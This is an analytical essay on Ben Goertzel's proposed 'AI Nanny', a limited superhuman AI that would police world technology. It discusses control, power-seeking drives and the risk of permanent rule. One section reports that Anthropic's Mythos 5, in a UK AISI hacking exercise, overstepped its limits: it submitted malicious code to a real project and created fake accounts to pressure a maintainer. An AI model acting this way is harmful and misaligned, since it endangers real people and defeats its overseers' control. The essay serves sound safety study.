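# Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny: a limited superhuman AI to delay the singularity

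## What is the AI Nanny, and why did Goertzel propose it?

The AI Nanny is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, somewhat more intelligent than any human, that would watch over the whole world, block dangerous technology for a limited time and then hand over control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in 2011. He thought that machines far beyond human intelligence would probably be built and that nobody knew how to make them reliably good for people. He suggested that a more modest machine could keep order while people worked that out.

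When Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, he was trying to build advanced AI himself. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduces him as chairman of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, chief executive of the companies Novamente and Biomind, and leader of OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, whereas a "narrow" AI, such as a search engine, does one kind of task. Goertzel also advised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a very different plan for making AGI safe.

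The fullest account of the proposal is a magazine essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), which H+ Magazine published in August 2011 and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reprinted on 5 September. Goertzel (2012) followed it with an academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, in the Journal of Consciousness Studies (volume 19, numbers 1–2, pages 96–111). Only the abstract of that paper is free to read, so the details of the design below come from the essay. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) briefly restated the plan as an "AGI Nanny", with some changes. Goertzel had written about the general theme earlier, in a section on "singularity stewardship" in *AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother* (Goertzel, 2004).

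### The singularity and what might stop it

The singularity is a rapid rise to far-superhuman intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work will also be better at designing machines, and its successors will be better still.

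The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave this reasoning a stricter form. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. One of his reasons for expecting AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers with foresight can produce it too. He argues that AI+ will follow because people can usually improve on whatever method produced the first AI.

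The last step works by repetition. Designers first build a machine that exceeds them in intelligence by some margin δ. If greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, that machine can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, and so on until the margins add up to AI++. This depends on the gain being proportionate. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, and there would be no explosion to delay. Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but thinks they are not the most likely obstacle.

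Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers separates situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, from motivational defeaters, in which capable agents choose not to bring about a singularity or act to stop it. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. His examples include prevention by legal, financial or military means, which he doubts could succeed indefinitely. They also include AI+ systems designed to be disinclined to create successors, and others with the power to stop anyone else from doing so. The AI Nanny roughly combines these last two examples in one machine.

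Goertzel's journal paper appeared in a symposium on this argument. The guest editor's *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) presents the Nanny as a way to constrain AI both internally and externally. Chalmers uses "internal" for constraints on an AI's makeup, above all its values, and "external" for constraints on its relations with people, such as confining it to a virtual world. The Nanny's built-in goals are internal constraints, and once in place the Nanny would be an external constraint on everybody else's AI.

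### The design

Goertzel describes the Nanny with a list of features, which he calls simplified and idealised. He meant the list to describe a general class of systems that people might build, and he allowed that a real one might drop or replace some features.

Goertzel describes the Nanny's intelligence as "mildly superhuman", by which he means that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is mild compared with a superintelligence, since on Chalmers's scale it is AI+, well short of AI++. But the gap would be vast for the people under the Nanny's supervision, and Goertzel relies on this when he explains how it would spot a rival project that was trying to outsmart it. He asks the reader to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person overseeing the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

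The Nanny would be connected to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a massive number of robots and be connected to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Goertzel's list doesn't put a government or an agency between the Nanny and this equipment, so it could detect a forbidden project and shut it down without anyone's approval.

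Its architecture would contain an explicit set of goals and a mechanism that selects whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them. OpenCog was a design of this broad type, and Goertzel and Pitt thought that it could take on goals suited to a Nanny. They also warned that writing goals into a system does not guarantee that the system will pursue them, because other processes inside it may intervene. For the Nanny, Goertzel lists seven preprogrammed goals:

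1. A strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals.
2. A strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence rapidly.
3. A duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A duty to stop anyone from developing technology that would endanger its pursuit of the other goals.
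6. A strong inhibition against doing anything whose outcome a large majority of people would reject, had they known of the action beforehand.
7. A duty to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its original goals.

The inhibitions against rewriting its goals and against rapid self-improvement make the Nanny a limited AI. They prevent it from taking the route by which it could become dramatically more intelligent, a restriction that Goertzel wants to be only temporary. The word "rapidly" still allows slow growth, and the list sets no limit on how far that growth could go over two centuries.

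Goertzel calls the 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and says he included the number for convenience of discussion. Goertzel and Pitt drop it and have the Nanny release control once there is a sufficient understanding of AGI design and ethics, however long that takes. The change matters because, unlike a fixed date, this condition requires someone to judge when it has been met, and that judge would most likely be the Nanny.

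The duty to abolish disease and scarcity goes well beyond guarding against dangerous inventions, and would involve the Nanny in medicine and much of the economy. But the plan needs this duty because a 200-year delay would otherwise deprive several generations of whatever a good singularity might have given them, including longer life. Goertzel considers the complaint that people might solve the safety problem after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He replies that under a Nanny that worked well, they would not die in the meantime and would be having a pretty good time.

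The duty to block technology is worded slightly oddly. It covers any technology that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals, so harm to humanity counts only indirectly. An engineered plague would qualify because the Nanny has a duty to reduce death, and a rival AI would also qualify. Read literally, the duty would also cover a method of communication that the Nanny could not monitor, even if it were harmless.

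The inhibition against unpopular actions depends on what people would think if they knew about them, so the Nanny would have to predict opinion but not hold a vote. In *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 describe this goal more loosely, as a reluctance to act against humanity's "extrapolated desires". Goertzel's version assumes only that people know about the action in advance, and otherwise takes their views as they are.

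Goertzel does not rank the seven goals. If a strong majority wanted a brain-enhancement technique that the Nanny judged a threat to its mission, one goal would require blocking it and another would forbid that. Goertzel and Pitt suggest elsewhere in their paper that an AGI might notice such conflicts and strike a balance, but life under the Nanny would depend heavily on how it did so.

### Why he rejected the other plans

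Giving a machine such powers needs a strong justification, and Goertzel's is the danger of the alternatives. He argues that technology lets people cause more and more destruction with less and less money, education and intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists, and to compare what they could do now with what they could do in a couple of decades. AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology might also go wrong without anyone intending harm. He then considers four responses from other writers and finds each inadequate.

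The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", under which society gives up selected dangerous technologies and keeps the rest. Goertzel doubts that anyone could enforce this, because regulators are slow and unsophisticated and have to watch more people as destruction becomes cheaper. But he says that selective relinquishment might work if an AI Nanny guided and enforced it, so his proposal is in effect Kurzweil's policy with a different enforcer.

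Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel objects on practical grounds, because he expects that China and Russia would see an opportunity and press ahead if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told Chalmers much the same. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first.

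Goertzel and Pitt give two further reasons to doubt that a ban on AGI would work. First, other countries can detect the physical traces of a nuclear test from a distance, but a secret AGI project might leave none. Second, nobody can say where narrow AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts, meeting largely to devise tests for progress towards AGI, reached no definitive conclusions. A regulator would have to decide how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot could be before it became illegal, and then stop a hedge-fund programmer from slipping better machine-learning code into a trading system. These are good points, but they also raise a problem for the Nanny, which would have to draw the same line. Goertzel would presumably reply that a more intelligent judge can draw it better.

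Yudkowsky hoped to build Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself without limit. Goertzel agrees that such a machine would be ideal, but he says that nobody has any idea how to make one. He thinks it would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI might come from a series of moderate breakthroughs alternating with ordinary engineering. A mathematical proof of friendliness seems remote to Goertzel and Pitt because it would require large advances in several branches of mathematics and an exact definition of "friendly", which moral philosophers have not supplied. If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, it would also need a formal model of the physical world.

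The last of the four was Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who thought that machines would probably supersede humanity and that people should accept this. De Garis contrasted "Terrans", who put human survival above everything, with "Cosmists", who see no reason to regret successors more intelligent and perhaps more ethical than ourselves. He gave little weight to a compromise in which people merge with machines, because he thought a grain of sand could in principle compute so much more than all human brains together that the human part of any hybrid would soon cease to matter. Goertzel answers that the end of humanity would not guarantee the arrival of anything better, since an accident might destroy all life and intelligence on Earth. This is his best reply of the four, because a Cosmist has as much reason as a Terran to fear that outcome.

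### From the premises to the conclusion

Goertzel sums up the case for a Nanny in five premises. In paraphrase:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less and less able to monitor it worldwide and forestall radically dangerous events.
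4. Building an AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than building something with a predictably high chance of launching a fully positive singularity.
5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The first four are factual claims, which he considers likely but not certain. The fifth, as he points out, is a value judgement, and it is the reason the Nanny is temporary. He concludes from these that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea.

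The conclusion also requires that a Nanny can be built before the dangers arrive. The premise about difficulty compares the Nanny only with a safe superintelligence, which is about the hardest project in the field. The most serious danger is a self-improving AI that somebody launches without much regard for safety, and Goertzel and Pitt say it is unclear whether a Nanny is easier to build than that. They imagine two teams starting from the same code, one working on a Nanny and the other hurrying towards a singularity. Chalmers explains why the order matters. Later AI+ systems may come under the control of earlier ones, but if the first AI+ strongly values creating greater ones, there may be nothing in place to restrain it.

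Goertzel's argument also has no premise about how much harm the Nanny would do. A machine in charge of the world's robots and surveillance could fail on the same scale as the disasters it was meant to prevent, and even a successful one would take away a great deal of freedom. Goertzel accepts that the project is risky and says the real question is whether it beats the alternatives, but his premises describe only what is wrong with the alternatives. He answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny was switched on, when nobody could undo it.

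The premises also do not rule out human institutions. The claim that people are losing the ability to monitor technology comes close, but it describes a trend that better tools or treaties might reverse. Some of Goertzel's own evidence supports this. He argues that a Nanny could get the surveillance it needs because surveillance technology is advancing fast, and he cites the writer David Brin's argument that everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. He also argues that governments might agree to install a Nanny because the world is moving towards greater unity and cooperation will come more easily once leaders grasp the risks. Governments that could watch everything and had learned to cooperate might be able to police dangerous technology themselves, with narrower AI to help them. Goertzel does not explain why conditions would become good enough for people to install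 a Nanny but not good enough for them to do without one.

The premises are a reasonable case for studying the AI Nanny and a weaker one for trying to build it. Goertzel ends the essay closer to calling for study. He describes it as "more of a 'call to brains'" than a call to arms, and invites readers to think about what a Nanny might be like and to come up with something better. He says that the idea irritates him, that he loves freedom and would like the full singularity at once, and that he reached his view "gradually and reluctantly". He defends the Nanny much as one might defend government, as an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary.

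The journal paper, by contrast, is more a forecast than a recommendation. According to its abstract, Goertzel explores one plausible way in which a motivational defeater might come about. The abstract also allows for two kinds of Nanny, one that delays the singularity until humanity understands it better and one that forestalls it "eternally". The eternal kind conflicts with the essay's premise against permanent constraints on technology, but it fits Chalmers's framework better. His argument puts superintelligence within a few centuries, which could still happen if a Nanny took charge this century and stepped down after 200 years. Such a Nanny would contradict only the expectation that AI++ follows AI+ within decades. A Nanny would have to serve a second term or never leave to explain why no singularity had happened centuries from now. The essay does mention relaunching it for another couple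 of hundred years if the hard problems remain unsolved.

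## Could an AI Nanny be built safely and in time?

Goertzel says the Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply to the symposium papers, says it would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. These claims can both be true, because a Nanny may be harder to build than an AI that nobody has tried to make safe and still easier than one that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

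An AI Nanny would be at least as hard to build as an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because a team that can build a Nanny can also build the ordinary AI by leaving out the surveillance, the robots and the special goals. Chalmers says that the Nanny is "certainly much more difficult", but he gives no argument for the "much", and the plan's chances depend heavily on how much harder it is.

Goertzel argues, against a critic who thought the Nanny would be the harder project, that it would be easier to build than an AI that improves itself without limit. An AI of the latter kind has to keep its goals while it rewrites itself, which raises philosophical and technical problems that nobody has solved. He adds that there is a huge and probably irreducible uncertainty in making something massively more intelligent than its makers. A Nanny barred from improving itself rapidly avoids much of this.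 He describes the remaining work as "merely" a very difficult piece of large-scale science and engineering, and in 2011 he thought people could finish it in a couple of decades if they really tried.

If Goertzel is wrong and a Nanny is no easier to build than a Friendly AI, there is little point in a Nanny, because the same effort would produce a Friendly AI. If Chalmers is wrong and the extra work of building safely is trivial, a safety-minded team with a slight lead could finish first. If both are right, there is good reason to build a Nanny rather than a Friendly AI, but a less careful team will probably finish first.

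### The race against ordinary AI

Chalmers expects that by the time a team has built a Nanny at intelligence level n, an ordinary AI at level n+1 will already exist, making the Nanny obsolete. This undermines Goertzel's comparison of the Nanny to a person supervising chimps, because the Nanny would be less intelligent than the system it had to supervise. The year before, a reader commenting on Goertzel's essay had made a rougher version of the objection, predicting that several human-level AGIs would appear at around the same time and that the Nanny might not be the most powerful.

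Even if the Nanny is harder to build, it would not necessarily be finished later. A team could do much of the Nanny-specific work in advance, or alongside the work on intelligence, and so lose little time at the end. The Nanny's equipment might also make up for lower intelligence. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay (Althaus 2011, *LINK*), the commenter Oscar_Cunningham remarked that anyone who controlled all those robots and building systems would need only mildly intelligent software to do a lot of good. A level-n Nanny with the world's robots might well defeat a level-n+1 rival that had only a data centre. But governments and companies would have to connect their equipment to the Nanny before the rival appeared, and they are unlikely to do that for a machine that nobody has finished.

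Chalmers himself considers one solution, a worldwide Manhattan Project for the Nanny with far more resources than any other project. Goertzel also mentions the Manhattan Project, as proof of what people can do when they want something badly enough. But effort alone does not help if others are making an effort too. The Nanny project would need enough extra resources to make up for its handicap, and would have to keep that advantage until it finished. Chalmers thinks it is far from clear that the world could co-ordinate to that degree.

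Chalmers also warns that if even one rogue project broke away before the Nanny was complete, the consequences could be worse than if nobody had tried to build one. He does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a worldwide project would bring together the best researchers and teach them how to build AI+. A group that left with this knowledge could skip the Nanny-specific work and overtake its former colleagues. Goertzel wants an open, international process so that the developers cannot secretly keep control for themselves, but this openness would also make it easier to break away. Chalmers still concludes that the idea deserves serious consideration.

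### What a year's delay might cost

Recent measurements give a rough sense of how much a delay could matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

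Goertzel and Pitt imagined two teams that start from the same code. Suppose one spends 12 months on work that only a Nanny needs, such as testing its goals, and its model does not otherwise improve, while the other carries on as before. If the length of tasks a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in a year, so the second team's model ends the year handling tasks about ten times as long (2^3.3 ≈ 10). If both models began with tasks that take a person a week, the second team's would finish with tasks that take about ten weeks. On the same trend, a three-month delay would leave the first team's model behind by a factor of about 1.8, and a two-year delay by a factor of about 100.

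This is only an illustration, since task length is not general intelligence and a tenfold increase does not correspond to any number of Chalmers's levels. METR's main measure covers tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software. Models did worse when METR tested their judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff thought none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

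The arithmetic is fairly robust to measurement error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The example depends only on the doubling time, and a 10 per cent change would put the tenfold gap between about eightfold and thirteenfold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

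A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a year's delay would leave the Nanny team behind by much less than a factor of ten in practical work.

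Other evidence suggests that the handicap could grow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling may already include some of this acceleration, so multiplying the two could count it twice, but a year's delay leaves a team further behind whenever progress speeds up. And if AI is better at work with checkable answers than at work that needs judgement, the rival would get more help from its own AI than the Nanny team would. Making a model more capable at coding mostly involves checkable answers, while deciding whether a Nanny has understood its duties mostly takes judgement.

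### Is a safe Nanny as hard as Friendly AI?

The first team to build an AI Nanny would still need to be able to trust it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute suspected that a Nanny is "FAI-complete", meaning that building one safely would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI, because its designers would have to specify its goals correctly and keep them stable. If they are right, Goertzel's comparison fails, because a safe Nanny would be little easier to build than a Friendly AI.

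Goals are hard to specify because human values are complicated and a simple statement of them leaves things out. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of a machine programmed to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to provide. The Nanny's duty to end scarcity has the same weakness, since a machine can end a housing shortage by building houses or by making people content without them. Its duty to help abolish "involuntary" death would require it to decide whether a person who chooses to die has chosen freely, which doctors and courts already find difficult.

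Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the possibility that a powerful AI could have good effects if it respected most human values, in which case an imperfect specification might be enough. The LessWrong commenter MinibearRex therefore went too far in thinking that anyone able to program suitable goals into a superhuman AI must already be able to state all of human morality. A Nanny whose only job was to stop rival AI projects would presumably need less moral knowledge than a machine that decided the whole future. But Goertzel's Nanny also has duties concerning health and wealth, and the power to carry them out everywhere at once.

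Vladimir Nesov went further in the same thread and said that the Nanny seemed "even harder" than Friendly AI. He argued that the usual arguments about the difficulty of Friendly AI apply to the Nanny with similar strength, and that its designers also want it to grant a specific wish. He is right that the Nanny has jobs a Friendly AI might not need, such as policing the world and then retiring. But the Nanny would not have to stay safe through unlimited self-improvement, which Goertzel considers the hardest part. Nesov does not show that the extra jobs add more difficulty than this removes.

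His other objection was that the proposal was amorphous enough "to shroud many AGI projects without essentially changing anything about them". A team that wanted to build AGI anyway could say it was working on a Nanny and carry on with no better understanding of the risks. This would matter even if a safe Nanny were possible, because outsiders would struggle to tell a careful project from a careless one until late in the work. The worry was plausible, since Goertzel was building AGI himself.

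A friendlier commenter, jimrandomh, thought that temporarily forbidding an AI to improve itself was probably a good safeguard during development and testing. But he argued that an AI with limited intelligence and full control over the world has most of the same safety problems as a full Friendly AI. One reason is that values can drift without any self-modification. A goal refers to things in the world, and both the world and the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it change. Suppose some people replace parts of their brains with electronics during the Nanny's term. The Nanny would have to decide whether the word "humans" in its goals covers these people, and it might decide wrongly. The inhibition against changing its goals would not help, because no goal would have changed.

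To correct misunderstandings of this sort, Goertzel would require the Nanny to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. Jimrandomh called this "a destabilizing factor and a security hole". To accept only good corrections, the Nanny must recognise bad ones, and if it could do that reliably it would hardly need correcting. Anyone who wanted to redirect it would present the change as a better interpretation of its original purpose. Jimrandomh suggested that the Nanny might listen only to a trustworthy group of exceptional thinkers, if they could keep their sanity and values through extremely long lives. That would reduce the risk but give a handful of people enormous influence.

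Goertzel accepts much of this. He calls the specification of goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and admits that the Nanny might also misinterpret its goal of being open-minded, and so closed-mindedly keep misinterpreting its other goals. He replies that people should get a feel for how a Nanny behaves before giving it too much power. This is reasonable, but with it he gives up the idea that limiting the Nanny's intelligence removes the danger, and is left with the narrower claim that a limit makes the problem smaller. That claim holds up on the evidence from this debate, but the premise that a Nanny is *significantly* easier to build than Friendly AI is much less secure.

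### Would it seek power?

Goertzel is more confident that the Nanny wouldn't turn itself into a dictator. He asks what would make it greedy or selfish, and says that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. In his view, an AI whose architecture inclines it towards certain goals has no reason to replace them. He answers the worry that the Nanny would behave like a human tyrant, but not the worry that it would seek more power to achieve its original goals.

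The second group draws on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems with almost any goals would develop "basic AI drives". As Sotala and Yampolskiy explain, such systems would seek resources because these help with nearly every goal, and would try to survive so that they could keep pursuing their goals. They would also try to improve themselves, whether or not their designers intended this. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI that has to compete with others of about equal power, whereas the Nanny would have no such rivals.

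But the argument also works without competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version that depends only on planning. He expects many intelligent agents to pursue things such as resources, because these raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. A machine alone on a planet would still find more energy and more computers useful. Muehlhauser pressed this point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), arguing that because intelligent systems make plans, a superhuman one would see that it could achieve more by getting around any rule its designers had added to restrain it.

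Goertzel agreed that power is useful for many goals but denied that AI systems will therefore pursue it. He thought that this step assumes a process like natural selection, which careful engineering could avoid. He also pointed out that a "wide range" of goals is not nearly all of them, so the systems people build might fall outside it. These objections have some force against the general thesis, but they do not help the Nanny, because its designers would deliberately give it the goal of keeping power. In his answer to Omohundro, Goertzel says that the Nanny's goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years.

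Goertzel's answer to Omohundro also has an exception for the case in which somebody gets past the Nanny's defences and creates an AI of similar power, which is what Chalmers predicts. So Goertzel's reassurance about the Nanny's motives holds only if the Nanny prevents such a rival. If it fails, the two machines would compete in the way Omohundro describes, and the Nanny would have a strong reason to make itself more intelligent. Only its inhibition against doing so rapidly would restrain it, and Goertzel does not say whether that inhibition would hold.

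In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would very likely have its goal "subverted" and end up pursuing something less idiotic, since in practice intelligence and goals depend on each other. This is another difficulty for his proposal, which relies on the Nanny keeping the goals its designers gave it. One can reconcile the two claims, because the Nanny would be only mildly superhuman and its goals would not be idiotic. But designers would still need to know which goals would survive at a given level of intelligence, and Goertzel offers no way to tell. On Muehlhauser's view, the Nanny's goals would be more stable, because an AI is more likely to achieve its goals if it keeps them, but they would also be harder to correct if they were wrong.

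Near the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but conceded that he could rationally defend only the claim that it "might". That claim is enough to justify research, but it is weak support for activating a machine that nobody could later switch off.

### What trained models change

Goertzel expected AGI to come from systems such as OpenCog, which contain explicit goals, and he thought that making a Nanny out of one was "probably not too much of an issue". He thought it might be harder with an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked. The leading AI systems of 2026 belong on the harder side of this distinction, although they are not copies of the brain. Developers train them by adjusting the numbers in a large neural network until its outputs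 improve, and the trained network contains no list of goals that an engineer can edit. Developers can give such a model written rules, but its tendency to obey them also comes from training.

Critics in 2011 worried about how to define a word like "harm" precisely enough for a machine. Training on enormous amounts of human writing has eased this problem, since models now use such words much as people do, but a model that can recognise harm may still cause it.

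In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

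To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

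These experiments covered one kind of task, and nobody had trained the model to be a guardian. They still count against a design that consists largely of stated duties and inhibitions. Goertzel meant the Nanny's goals to govern its behaviour directly. With a trained model, developers have to establish by experiment the link between its statements about what is right and its behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry about specifying goals has therefore become less pressing, while getting a machine to act on those goals has become a separate problem.

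The findings also complicate Goertzel's advice to test the Nanny before giving it much power. Early trials would have to be simulated or small-scale, and a model might behave badly in them because it believed that no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. Good behaviour would be hard to interpret too, since it might not continue once the Nanny controlled real robots. More trials would help, but if they took six months, a rival's model would by then be able to handle tasks about three times as long, on METR's trend.

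## Would an AI Nanny be a tyranny, and would it ever give up power?

Goertzel agrees with people who call his plan odious, but he replies that government is also odious and apparently necessary. He suspects that without governments, gangs of armed thugs would dominate the world and impose something worse. Stone Age people managed without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government necessary and provided the means to run it. Goertzel thinks technology will likewise make an AI Nanny necessary and provide the means to run it.

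The analogy shows that new dangers can justify controls that people would otherwise reject, but not that they justify a ruler whom nobody can remove. Goertzel quotes Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government apart from all the others, but Churchill was defending a system that lets people dismiss their rulers. Even under a dictator, some people can emigrate, soldiers can refuse orders, and everyone else can wait for the dictator to die. The Nanny would rule the whole planet through robots and would not grow old. It would also have a duty to block threatening technology, including most of the tools that a resistance movement might use.

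Whether an AI Nanny would be a tyranny depends partly on whether the word means cruelty or unchecked power. Goertzel addresses cruelty when he says the Nanny would have no reason to become greedy or selfish. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people would be unfree even under a kind Nanny.

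In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) concedes that a Nanny would in a sense be a kind of "police state". He thinks that compassionate ethics and an end to scarcity would make it very different from the police states of history. A few lines earlier, though, he dismisses a global police state as a way to halt technology, calling it very difficult, ethically questionable and probably ineffective. He must therefore be relying on the Nanny to police far better than any human government could, and its critics doubt that it would.

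### Surveillance and permanent rule

Bostrom has made the strongest case for preventive surveillance, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 who were willing and able to do it. Police who acted only after a crime would be too late to prevent the destruction.

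Bostrom argues that to survive such an invention, a society would need to catch nearly everyone who tried to use it. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. This is close to the Nanny's surveillance, but Bostrom is more careful than Goertzel about when it would be justified. He leaves open whether there is any possible invention that would require it.

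He is also more explicit about the risks. The same equipment could help a despot rule the world permanently, and he warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each of them only the information it needs. Goertzel's Nanny has no such division, since one machine would watch, judge and enforce. Goertzel could answer that a committee would be too slow to stop a superhuman rival AI. That may be true, but it is a weaker reason for giving the Nanny sole charge of everything else.

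The economist Bryan Caplan studied how such power might end in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the important changes came from the top, after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous leaders replaced them. Caplan concluded that succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes. He also thought that freer countries mattered because they showed both subjects and rulers that another system worked better.

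None of this would help against a Nanny, which would have no foreign enemies, no neighbours to compare it with and no successor until it accepted one. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are only guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought people's safety depended on having more than one government. Caplan had human regimes in mind, and a Nanny that followed Goertzel's list faithfully would leave people much freer than Stalin did, but if it didn't, they would have lost the usual ways of escaping its rule.

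### Who would install it?

Goertzel accepts that setting up a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking everybody else's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. Neither route would give most of humanity a say, because even cooperation among the strongest governments would leave out weaker countries and the citizens of strong countries that are not democracies.

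Goertzel has elsewhere given reasons to doubt both routes. In 2012 he and Pitt were strongly sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if their members are saints. They warned that outsiders may subvert the leaders or use force against the group, and that a member may defect for power or money. They were discussing secret AGI projects, but the warning applies even more to a group that wants to install a ruler for the world. As for cooperation, they pointed out that governments struggle to agree even about nuclear weapons and pollution. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel described having a benevolent, democratic world government set the pace of AGI as a pleasant idea for science fiction.

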